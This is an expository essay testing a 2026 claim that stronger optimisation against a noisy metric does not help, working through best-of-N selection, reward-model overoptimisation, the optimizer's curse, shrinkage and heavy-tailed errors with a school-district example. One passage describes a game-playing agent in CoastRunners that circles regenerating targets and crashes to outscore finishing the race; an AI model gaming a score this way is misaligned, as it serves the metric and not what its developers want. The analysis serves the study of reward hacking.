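# Goodhart's law under strong optimisation, and remedies beyond better measurement

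## The claim to be tested and the ideas it needs

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once they use it as a target. For example, a school district wants children to learn but cannot observe learning directly, so it rewards its schools for test scores. A few years later, scores have risen, but nobody is sure whether children are learning more. The law comes from economics, and it matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models to increase numerical scores that stand in for what the developers want.

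In March 2026, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov put forward a strong version of Goodhart's law near the end of *Photons = Tokens*, a paper mostly about the energy costs and economics of AI computation. They argue that when developers optimise a system against a metric of good behaviour, stronger optimisation "does not help" and "only better proxies" do, by which they mean less noisy ones. They call the problem "a structural feature" of optimising against imperfect metrics and deny that engineering can solve it "at fixed measurement quality". They base this on a short model of a noisy score and an analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

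The passage contains three theses, and they can stand or fall separately.

The futility thesis is that more optimisation does not help. This could mean that optimising the score harder produces no more of what is really wanted, or only that the genuine share of the improvement stays the same. The difference matters a great deal to a developer. The paper's model supports only the second, weaker claim, because in it genuine improvement and waste grow together "in fixed proportion".

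According to the noise thesis, only a less noisy measure helps. A single remedy that works without changing the score would refute it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests possible remedies of this kind. It distinguishes finding metrics closer to the goal from stopping people gaming them, and for the second it proposes secrecy, randomisation, using several metrics, and choosing the metric after the fact.

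The structural thesis is harder to interpret, because "structural" might mean that no technique can remove the effect entirely, or that no technique can reduce it. The condition "at fixed measurement quality" keeps the claim fairly narrow, but elsewhere in the paper Litowitz and colleagues say that no finite metric can fully capture an objective, which would be true however good the measurement became. An effect that can't be removed can still be reduced. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward comes from a learned model, and then lists several ways to mitigate it.

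### From monetary targets to universities

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) whose past relationship with incomes looked most stable. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the aggregates the banks had picked. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

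The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example is similar to the school district's. The more an upper-second-class degree becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes between students.

Both wordings are about the link between measure and goal. Neither mentions the goal itself getting worse or distinguishes light pressure from heavy. The 2026 claim is more specific than the law it invokes, which makes it testable.

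### The terms, in one school district

The goal is what the district really wants, which here is learning. This is already a simplification. Manheim points out that people want schooling to produce satisfied lives, employable adults, curious minds and informed citizens, and that these aims take a long time to show and often conflict. The mathematical models still treat the goal as a single number.

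The proxy is the measurable score that the district pursues instead of the goal. The error is the proxy minus the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same subtraction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Some of the error may be random, as when a class guesses well on the day. Some may be systematic. For example, if the test has no essay, every score leaves out writing, and testing more pupils will not correct this.

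Optimisation pressure is how hard the district pursues the score. In the simplest case, the district tries N teaching programmes and keeps the one with the highest average result, a method called best-of-N selection. With N = 1 there is no pressure. AI developers do the same with text when a language model drafts N answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

Pressure can also change where the candidates come from. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A teacher's policy might give even odds to a discussion lesson and a test drill, and a language model's policy gives a probability to each possible answer. Training shifts those probabilities towards whatever scores well. To say how far they have moved, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this training.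 For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers that the new policy gives:

KL(new ‖ old) = average under the new policy of log [ new(answer) / old(answer) ]

The result is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Selecting among a policy's outputs also shifts the policy, without any retraining. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with two equally likely outcomes, and the same reasoning applies to the teacher. Suppose half of the possible lesson plans are drills and half are discussions, and drills always score higher. If the teacher draws four plans at random and keeps the top scorer, it will be a discussion only when all four are discussions, which happens one time in sixteen. The KL divergence from the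 original even odds is then about 0.46 nats. Drawing more plans can't raise it above log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the divergence when the teacher always drills.

The common formula for best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 0.64 for the same four draws and grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the true distance when each answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the N. In that case, a search through 1,000 candidates corresponds to about 5.9 nats and one through 60,000 to about 10, so the distance grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

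Most of what language models do can't be scored with a ready-made test. Developers therefore collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its score becomes the proxy. To check whether the goal improves as the proxy rises, experimenters must measure the goal too, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with one large reward model, called the gold reward model, and trained other reward models on its labels. Overoptimisation is the range of optimisation pressure in which the proxy still rises while the goal, or the gold score used in its place, falls.

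Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy step by step towards higher reward, used far more KL than best-of-N, both while improving the gold score and while later lowering it. KL divergence includes changes to the policy that may have nothing to do with the reward, so a small, well-aimed change can matter more than a large one.

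### Four meanings of "distortion"

Litowitz and colleagues conclude that distortion "grows with optimization pressure". Whether it does depends on which of four things "distortion" means: the gap between proxy and goal, the share of the proxy's gain that is false, the weakening of the correlation between proxy and goal among the candidates that survive selection, or a fall in the goal itself.

The numbers below are invented. Three districts each choose the top scorer from 10 teaching programmes, and then from 1,000. Gains in learning and in score are on the same scale, in points above an average programme. The last column gives the correlation between score and learning among all possible programmes that score high enough to be chosen this way.

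| District | Programmes tried | Score gain | Learning gain | Gap | False share of gain | Correlation near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Ashford | 1,000 | 34 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Brookfield | 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Brookfield | 1,000 | 34 | 8 | 26 | 76% | 0 |
| Carlton | 10 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Carlton | 1,000 | 34 | 3 | 31 | 91% | −0.3 |

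In Ashford the gap more than doubles and the correlation weakens, but the false share stays the same and the children learn about twice as much. A school board that watched only the gap would stop a search that was working. The correlation weakens because programmes near the top all have similar scores, and luck accounts for a larger share of the small differences between them than of the differences across the whole range.

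Brookfield's extra search was wasted, and Carlton's did harm. From the scores alone nobody could tell the three districts apart.

Theorists have named these patterns but define them differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They test for this using the correlation between measure and goal among the top fraction of candidates, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also consider the goal's expected value. This lets them add a benign case, in which the correlation goes to zero while the goal keeps rising towards its maximum, as in Ashford. Their formal definition of "strong" is also stricter, because it requires the goal to fall towards its lowest possible value. In Carlton, learning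 has fallen from 8 to 3 and the correlation is negative, so the case is strong by the 2024 test but not yet by the 2025 one.

### Four mechanisms, and the one that noise describes

The table does not show why the three districts differ. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

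Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for luck. The top scorer among a thousand programmes probably teaches well and probably also had a good year, so its score will tend to drop when the district repeats the test. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed (bell-curve) noise, and they hold that the effect occurs with every inexact metric. It is the mildest of the four types because the top scorer is still the best choice given the scores. It may explain part of what Goodhart saw in 1975, since a central bank that picks the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record is partly selecting for luck.

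In extremal Goodhart, very high scores come from conditions in which the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Across ordinary schools, an extra half-hour of practice tests each week might well go with more learning. But a programme that gets the highest scores with six hours of practice tests a day is outside anything the district has observed. The district may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, or the relationship itself may change at such extremes.

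Causal Goodhart occurs when whoever uses the metric changes it in a way that does not advance the goal. If the district rounds up everyone's marks, scores rise without any increase in learning, and the marks become less useful for identifying who needs help. This can happen even if nobody was mistaken about how marks and learning were related beforehand, because the intervention itself changes the relationship.

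Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. In his later paper, Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Because the pupils want good grades, the teacher should expect many questions that disrupt the lesson.

A model that treats the error as independent noise describes only regressional Goodhart, not the other three kinds. In such a model, the noise has the same distribution for programmes that teach well and programmes that teach badly, and that distribution does not depend on what the district does or who learns about the metric. Litowitz and colleagues base their claim on this model.

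Treating the proxy as the goal plus independent noise may leave out what matters most in practice. Gao and colleagues show that if the goal follows a bell curve, and the noise either follows one too or stays within narrow bounds, the expected goal must keep rising with the proxy. In their experiments, the gold score, which stood in for the goal, rose and then fell. They infer that either the noise breaks those assumptions or some other mechanism is at work.

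The example that Litowitz and colleagues call vivid does not fit their model either. In it, an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. The agent circled through regenerating targets, hit other boats and caught fire, and it outscored every strategy that finished the course. It could have repeated that score in the next race, so the score was not due to luck.

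## What follows when the error is independent bell-curve noise

Unlike the CoastRunners score, many scores are wrong mostly because of luck. For example, the school district might try a programme in a single class that has flu in the week of the test, so the programme's score comes out too low. Litowitz and colleagues assume that all error is of this kind, which lets them work out how more optimisation affects the goal.

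### Deriving the constant share

The model starts from one equation:

m = θ + ε

Here θ (theta) is a programme's true effect on learning, ε (epsilon) is the error, and m is the score. All three are distances from the average programme, so each averages zero. Their standard deviations, which say how widely they spread, are σθ, σε and σm. Because the error is independent of the true effect, the squares of the standard deviations (the variances) add up:

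σm² = σθ² + σε²

The squared correlation between score and true effect is then

ρ² = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between programmes. If σθ and σε are both 1, the share is one half.

The district now tries N programmes and keeps the top scorer. Let a(N) be the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple exact formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, for N up to 100 million. The expected proxy gain is

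G = σm × a(N)

Litowitz and colleagues approximate a(N) as √(2 ln N), which is accurate only when N is very large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that for four candidates the approximation gives 1.67 instead of about 1.03. For 100 candidates it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

The remaining step is to find how much of the top score is genuine. When θ and ε both follow bell curves, the best forecast of θ from m is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of θ and m divided by the variance of m. The covariance is just σθ², since the error adds nothing to it, so the slope is σθ²/σm², which is ρ². A programme that scores m therefore has an expected true effect of ρ²m. The district chooses by score alone, so this holds for the winner as it does for any other programme, and the expected genuine gain is

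F = ρ²G

The rest of the gain, (1 − ρ²)G, is false. Changing N changes G but not ρ², so the genuine share of the gain stays the same however many programmes the district tries.

Litowitz and colleagues state only that the noise is independent. The share is constant only if the forecast is also a straight line, which always holds for bell curves but can fail for other error distributions.

Animal breeders have long used the same equation, a connection Hu and Tang point out. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest cattle gets calves that are heavier than average, but by only a fraction of the parents' advantage. That fraction is the heritability of weight, which corresponds to ρ².

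### More candidates, more of the goal

With σθ = σε = 1, the model gives these figures:

| Programmes tried | a(N) | Proxy gain | Genuine gain | False gain | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 50% |

The false gain grows without limit, as Litowitz and colleagues say, but so does the genuine gain. Their claim that stronger optimisation "does not help" contradicts their own equation, in which the goal rises with every increase in N. They come close to acknowledging this when they compare the model with Heisenberg's principle. In physics, they write, a more precise position forces a less precise momentum, whereas in their model "there is no strict tradeoff". They also call the false gain "pure gaming", but it comes from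 the winner's luck, since nobody in the model is gaming anything.

Extra search brings diminishing returns. Going from 100 programmes to 10,000 adds 0.95 to the genuine gain, and going from 10,000 to a million adds only 0.72. If each trial costs money, at some point testing another thousand programmes will not be worth the expense, which is a reason to stop even though more searching would still add to the genuine gain.

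It is also worth comparing search with the remedy that Litowitz and colleagues recommend. A perfect test, with no noise at all, would give the district a genuine gain of 2.51 from 100 programmes. The noisy test gives 2.72 from 10,000. So in this example a hundredfold increase in search is worth slightly more than removing every trace of error. With a fixed budget the best plan is a mixture. Suppose the district can afford 10,000 class trials, and that the errors in separate trials are independent:

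- 10,000 programmes tried once each give a genuine gain of 2.72.
- 100 programmes tried 100 times each give about 2.50.
- 2,000 programmes tried five times each give about 3.14.

All these gains are relative to the average candidate, which matters if the district already has a programme that is better than most of the new ones. In an extreme case, every new programme is worse than the existing one by 0.5, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If the district tries one new programme and switches whenever it scores higher than the existing one, it will switch to a worse programme 31% of the time. If it tries ten and applies the same rule to the best scorer, it will do so 97% of the time. More search does harm here, even though the noise is independent and bell-shaped, because the new programmes do not differ in quality.

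Hu and Tang derive this case for AI systems that repeatedly edit themselves and keep whatever scores better. If all the edits are equally bad, each accepted edit registers as an improvement while true performance drifts down. How often this happens in practice is less clear. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In a pre-registered run on one task, sorting bank customers' queries, scores on the 16 questions used for selection rose by 12.5 points. Accuracy on 600 other questions ended 0.6 points lower, with a standard error of 0.7, which is consistent with no change.

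Hu and Tang also tested the constant-share formula fairly directly. They split a large set of questions in two, used one part to choose the best of each batch of four rewrites, and used the other to measure how good the winner really was. They compared the genuine share of the winner's advantage over its batch with the share the formula predicts. Across nine settings, and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula missed by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, so that true quality did not follow a bell curve as the formula assumes. They took the spread and the noise from the same data, so the result supports the equation more than it shows that the share can be forecast in advance. Still, the formula seems roughly right for the noise that comes from using a small sample of questions.

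### Widening the range of candidates

The district can change ρ² without changing the test, because ρ² depends on σθ, the spread of true quality among the candidates, as well as on σε. This contradicts Litowitz and colleagues, who hold that only a lower σε helps.

Suppose it stops trying minor variations on one reading scheme and tries programmes that differ widely, so that σθ rises from 1 to 2 while σε stays at 1. The genuine share becomes 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. With 100 programmes, the genuine gain rises from 1.77 to 4.49, while the false gain falls from 1.77 to 1.12 because luck has less influence on which programme comes top. The wider range will include more terrible programmes as well as more excellent ones, but the terrible ones do little harm beyond the expense of trying them, since they rarely come top.

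This is not a better proxy in the sense Litowitz and colleagues use. They say explicitly that a better proxy means a lower σε², and the test is exactly as noisy as before. Someone defending the paper could reply that ρ², which they call "proxy quality", has gone up, but ρ² depends on the candidates as well as on the test's noise.

The effect also runs in reverse, as an experiment by Hu and Tang suggests. They used GEPA, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a validation set. The task, TREC, was to sort questions by type, and the validation set had 16 questions. Starting from a basic program, GEPA measured an improvement of about 45 points, of which 18.5 were real. Starting from its own best earlier program, it measured 25 points, of which 1.6 were real. With the same number of questions but much less left to gain, the real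 share fell from about 41% to 6%. This is not a clean test of the independent-noise model, because GEPA reuses its validation questions throughout a run, and Hu and Tang found that where it heavily overstated its gains, the excess was 1.1 to 1.9 times what their formula predicts.

The spread has to be in the programmes' true values, and the noise has to stay the same. If a programme is unlike anything the district has seen, the test might also measure it badly, and σε would then rise along with σθ. Even so, the amount luck can add is limited. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that for light-tailed noise, including the bell curve, the expected false gain can't exceed σε√(2 ln N), whatever the candidates' true values. The paper uses this bound for an AI system that keeps the best of several test readings. With σε = 1 and 10,000 programmes, the bound is 4.29.

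### The optimizer's curse

Business analysts know the false gain as a form of disappointment. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a company that pays for estimates of what several investments are worth and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen investments will be worth less than the company expected, on average over many such decisions.

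The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Compare the chosen investment with the one that is truly best:

1. The truly best investment is worth at least as much as the chosen one. So the chosen one's estimate exceeds its own value by at least as much as it exceeds the value of the truly best.
2. The chosen investment also has the highest estimate. So its estimate exceeds the value of the truly best by at least as much as the truly best's own estimate does.
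3. The truly best investment's own estimate is right on average, so that last excess averages zero. The company's expected disappointment is therefore zero or more.

Nothing in this argument requires a bell curve, or errors that are independent of each other.

Smith and Winkler also calculated the disappointment for bell-curve errors. With three equally good options it is 0.85 of the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54. It shrinks as the options become more different. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the disappointment at 0.54 when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, which understated how much the curse persists among clearly different options.

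Even experts still make this mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler. All but two used an evaluation method open to this kind of over-optimism.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with a prior, meaning a description of how true values were likely to be distributed before anyone measured them. In the bell-curve model this comes down to pulling each score towards the average, an operation called shrinkage. If the average programme is at zero and programme i has noise σᵢ, then

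forecast for programme i = bᵢ × score, where bᵢ = σθ² / (σθ² + σᵢ²)

When the noise is the same for every programme, bᵢ is ρ². The forecasts are then right on average, so the district is no longer disappointed. But multiplying every score by the same number does not change their order, so the district chooses the same programme as before and pupils learn no more. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make the general point that the loss from picking the wrong option depends only on the option chosen, not on the accuracy of the estimates. From simulations of experiments with two options, they recommend uncorrected averages to anyone who only wants to choose well.

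When trials have different amounts of noise, this can change which programme the district should choose. Let σθ = 1, and suppose one programme scored 3 in a trial with noise of 2, while another scored 1.5 in a much larger trial with noise of 0.5. For the first programme, b is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so its score shrinks to 0.6. For the second, b is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so its score shrinks only to 1.2, and the district should choose it even though its original score was half as high.

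The benefit of shrinkage can be large when there are many candidates. Suppose that 50 programmes have noise of 2 and another 50 have noise of 0.5. If the district picks the highest raw score, the winner nearly always comes from the badly measured half, and the expected genuine gain is about 1.0. If it picks the highest shrunken score, the expected gain is about 2.0. Even with 10,000 programmes, split the same way, picking the highest raw score would give only about 1.6. Shrinkage achieves its larger gain without improving any measurement, so it is a counterexample to the thesis that only less noise helps. The example uses the same kind of noise as the model behind that thesis.

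Shrinkage can also protect an existing programme whose value the district knows well. In the earlier example, where every new programme was worse by 0.5, each forecast shrinks to −0.5 and the district never switches. If the new programmes vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the district switches under Hu and Tang's version of the rule only when the measured advantage is more than 0.5. This threshold should be higher when the new programmes are worse on average or the test is noisier.

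Shrinkage can be useful even when the same noise distribution applies to everyone, if that distribution isn't a bell curve. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a score that is always 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability, when true values have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a score of −9 a true value of 1, so the candidate with the lower score is better.

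### What shrinkage requires

To use the formula, the district needs to know σθ and the noise of each trial. Ben-Haim asks where the district would get these distributions, and the answer affects the choice of programme as well as the forecast. In the example of the two programmes, the one that scored 1.5 is the better choice only if σθ is below about 1.9. If programmes really differ by more than that, the score of 3 is too high to dismiss as luck, and the district should choose the programme with that score.

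One answer is to estimate the prior from the scores themselves. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of σθ². Berman and colleagues describe this method, known as empirical Bayes, and its weaknesses. With only a few options, the estimate of σθ² is very noisy. If one option is far better than the rest, shrinkage can pull its estimated value down too much.

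*SAGE* (2026), a method for improving language-model prompts, uses this kind of shrinkage to discount the gains of the prompts it promotes. The discount was substantial because the noise in the measured gains was larger than the real differences between prompts.

Hu and Tang tested how well such corrections work over whole runs of self-improvement. Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, shrinkage largely removed the average overstatement in reported progress, though errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points remained in individual settings. It did not help in deciding which edits to accept. A Bayesian rule, with a prior taken from separate pilot runs, finished 2.1 points (standard error 1.1) behind the simple policy of accepting any edit that scored better. Its worst result, 5.7 points behind, came on a set of school mathematics problems where the prior was based on a single pilot run.

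These runs also broke an assumption of the model, because the systems used the same few questions in every round. An instruction that scored too high on them by chance kept its inflated score in every later comparison, and new edits had to beat that score. Hu and Tang suggest that this may have made the simple policy more cautious than it looks, leaving less for the Bayesian rule to correct. They found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a typical error of 5.7 points remained. This check used about a tenth of the resources that the search did.

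## How the result depends on extreme errors and on dependence

The constant share of genuine gain depends on errors following a bell curve, where an error of ten standard deviations is so unlikely that it would never turn up, however many programmes the district tried. Typing errors don't follow a bell curve. If a clerk adds an extra zero, a programme that scored 70 gets 700. Such mistakes may be too rare to affect the overall correlation between scores and learning, but a district that tries enough programmes and keeps the top scorer will eventually pick one with a mistyped score.

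A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In a power law, the usual example, each doubling of a large error divides its probability by about the same number, such as eight.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study such errors with the same model, which they write as M = G + ξ (score = goal + error). They examine how the correlation between score and goal among the top fraction α of candidates changes as α shrinks. They assume that the error is independent of the goal, except in one worst case.

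### Two tests with the same correlation

Suppose learning follows a bell curve across programmes, with a standard deviation of 1, and the district can use either of two tests. On both tests, the error is independent of learning and also has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between score and learning is 0.71.

Test A's errors follow a bell curve, while Test B's follow a power law (a rescaled Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), so the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³ for large x. Test B's typical errors are smaller, with half below 0.44 in size, compared with 0.67 for Test A. But about one programme in 4,800 gains more than 10 points from error on Test B.

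| Share of programmes kept | Average learning, Test A | Average learning, Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.24 |
| Top 0.0001% | 3.50 | 0.05 |

With Test B, average learning peaks at 1.40 when the district keeps the top 3.5% of programmes. If it keeps a smaller share, average learning falls back towards zero, the average for all programmes. The top 0.01% have an average score of about 19, and only about 1% of that is genuine learning.

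The two tests are equally good by the standard of Litowitz and colleagues, because σε² and ρ² are the same for both. Their formula implies that half of any gain in score will be genuine on either test, which is right for Test A but badly wrong for Test B.

The results differ because the most likely way to reach a very high score depends on how errors are distributed. If errors follow a bell curve, each extra point of luck is much less likely than the last, so a programme with a very high score probably has some luck and some quality. If they follow a power law, a very high score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality combined with moderate luck.

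### From useful to useless to harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when goal and error both follow bell curves, the correlation among top candidates goes to zero, but extremely slowly. It is roughly proportional to 1/√(ln(1/α)), so to halve the correlation found among the top 1%, the district would have to select only about the top one in 100 million. The expected goal keeps rising as selection narrows.

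Exponential errors are a borderline case, in which optimising beyond a certain point neither helps nor harms. A programme's chance of one more point of luck is the same however lucky it has already been. Suppose that learning is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the error is exponential with the same standard deviation as learning. About 28% of programmes will score above 1. Their average learning is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for all programmes, and it stays at 0.74 however far above 1 the district sets the cutoff.

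If the error follows a power law and the true value is bounded, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top-scoring programmes. Suppose a programme must score at least 10 to pass. A programme with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and one with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Under a power law, the average overshoot is proportional to the error required. With a 1/x³ tail it is half that error, so when they pass, the better programme averages 14.5 and the worse one averages 15.

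The goal can have a heavy tail too. If a few programmes are far better than the rest and the error's tail is thinner than the goal's, a huge score most likely belongs to one of those few. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case the correlation between score and goal among top candidates approaches 1. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies these results to general-purpose AI, therefore stresses how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's.

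Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a similar result for best-of-N selection with a bounded goal and independent error. The result depends on the proportional rate at which errors become less likely as their size increases. If this rate keeps growing, as with a bell curve, the winner's expected goal value approaches the maximum as N grows. If the rate settles at a constant, the expected value levels off below the maximum, and if the rate shrinks to zero, the expected value returns to the average for an unselected candidate. The rate shrinks to zero for log-normal errors, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang had suggested from numerical calculations that the goal value rises, falls and then rises again, but the later theorem implies that any second rise must be temporary.

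These results describe the limit, which can take a very large number of candidates to approach. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found a clear downturn for Student t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. They found none with 30 degrees of freedom, although such errors must also eventually bring the goal back to the average. Selection from N candidates depends mostly on the top 1/N of scores, so a trial with 500 candidates reveals little about what would happen with 50,000.

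Independent error can't make the winner worse, on average, than a programme picked at random. A programme that teaches better needs less luck to come top, so its chance of winning is at least as high as a worse one's. Heavy-tailed independent error can therefore undo all the gains from earlier, lighter selection, but on average it can't do more damage than that.

### A rule of thumb and its limits

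El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a practical warning from the power-law case. It can be counterproductive, they suggest, to select a smaller fraction than

α ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1)

which is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. With a correlation of 0.9, they would select no more finely than about the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If this held generally, almost all selection by test score, citation count or benchmark would be too severe.

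The rule does not hold generally. It assumes that errors are independent of the goal and have thick tails, and the paper derives it for a bounded goal and small errors. For bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, the paper's own formula implies that the correlation among top candidates starts to be in doubt at about the top one in 50 billion. Even for power-law errors, the rule can be much too strict. In one of the paper's examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule would allow selecting the top one in 256, but the harmful effect appears only at about one in four million. For Test B, the rule would forbid any selection, yet keeping the top 3.5% was the best choice. The rule is better read as a reminder that a high overall correlation is weak evidence about the top few candidates.

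### When the error depends on the goal

In practice, errors often depend on what is being measured. Schools whose programmes teach badly may be the most tempted to coach pupils for the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for good and bad programmes, but has a thicker tail for worse ones. As selection tightens, the top scores come from worse and worse programmes, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

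When the error depends on the goal, strong optimisation can do harm even without heavy tails. Gui and colleagues show that if errors follow a bell curve whose spread varies with the goal, then as the search grows, extreme scores come from whichever level of the goal has the widest spread. If bad programmes have the noisiest scores, a large enough search does worse than picking at random. This happened in their simulations with budgets of up to 512 candidates. In one failing case, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, which is roughly the share of pairs it put in the right order.

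*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example that counts even more strongly against the idea that less noise always helps. Suppose learning across programmes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The first test has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2 for every programme. The second has the same noise for programmes whose learning is within one standard deviation of the average, but measures all the others perfectly. The second test is therefore never noisier than the first and is often far more accurate.

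Among the top 37% of scores, programmes chosen with the second test average more learning than those chosen with the first, 0.74 against 0.45. Among the top 1.8%, they average less, 0.32 against 1.10. The second test measures excellent programmes perfectly, so they can't get the luck they would need to compete with lucky ordinary ones. As selection becomes extreme, average learning grows without limit under the noisier test but stays bounded under the better one. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit under the better test as 0, but it is 1, because the best ordinary programmes need the least luck to score highly.) Reducing noise unevenly can therefore make the results of heavy selection worse.

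Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, goal and error both follow bell curves and may be correlated. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for the covariance between them. When selection is severe, the expected goal is approximately the score threshold multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal varies more than the error does, this fraction is always positive, so the goal keeps rising with the score and dependence only changes how fast. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8 under independence. It falls to 0.71 if c is 0.25, meaning that better programmes also tend to get luckier scores, and rises to 1 if c is −0.25. The fraction can be negative only if the error varies more than the goal and is strongly negatively correlated with it. High scores would then go with low learning from the start,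 so an ordinary pilot study could reveal the problem.

The outcome is much worse in their second case, where the goal follows an exponential distribution and large errors are more likely when the goal is small. Across all candidates, the error follows a power law. As the score threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent cases would suggest. This happens because, in this construction, a lighter tail means that large errors are associated more closely with very low values of the goal.

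The regimes that Majka and El-Mhamdi define can now be matched with these cases:

| Goal and error | Expected goal under extreme selection | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error | Rises without limit, and the score stays informative | No Goodhart effect |
| Both bell curves, with the goal varying more | Rises without limit, though the correlation goes to zero | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak |
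| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the average | Weak |
| Exponential goal, with large errors where the goal is low | Falls to the minimum | Strong |

By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's correlation test, the fourth of these cases is strong.

Whether the futility thesis, that stronger optimisation does not help, is true therefore depends on the type of error. It is false for the bell-curve noise that Litowitz and colleagues assume, but true for exponential errors once scores pass a certain level. For power-law errors it understates the problem, because further optimisation reverses earlier gains. If the error depends on the goal, the result can be worse than no optimisation at all. Litowitz and colleagues' two measures of quality, σε² and ρ², do not distinguish between these situations. Fixed measurement quality therefore does not determine how much optimisation is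 worthwhile, unless "quality" also covers the tail of the error and its dependence on the goal.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers can also optimise by training a language model on a reward, instead of selecting from a fixed set of candidates. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the model's KL divergence from the base model multiplied by a number β. They hope that keeping the model close to the base model will stop it from giving answers that the reward model badly misjudges.

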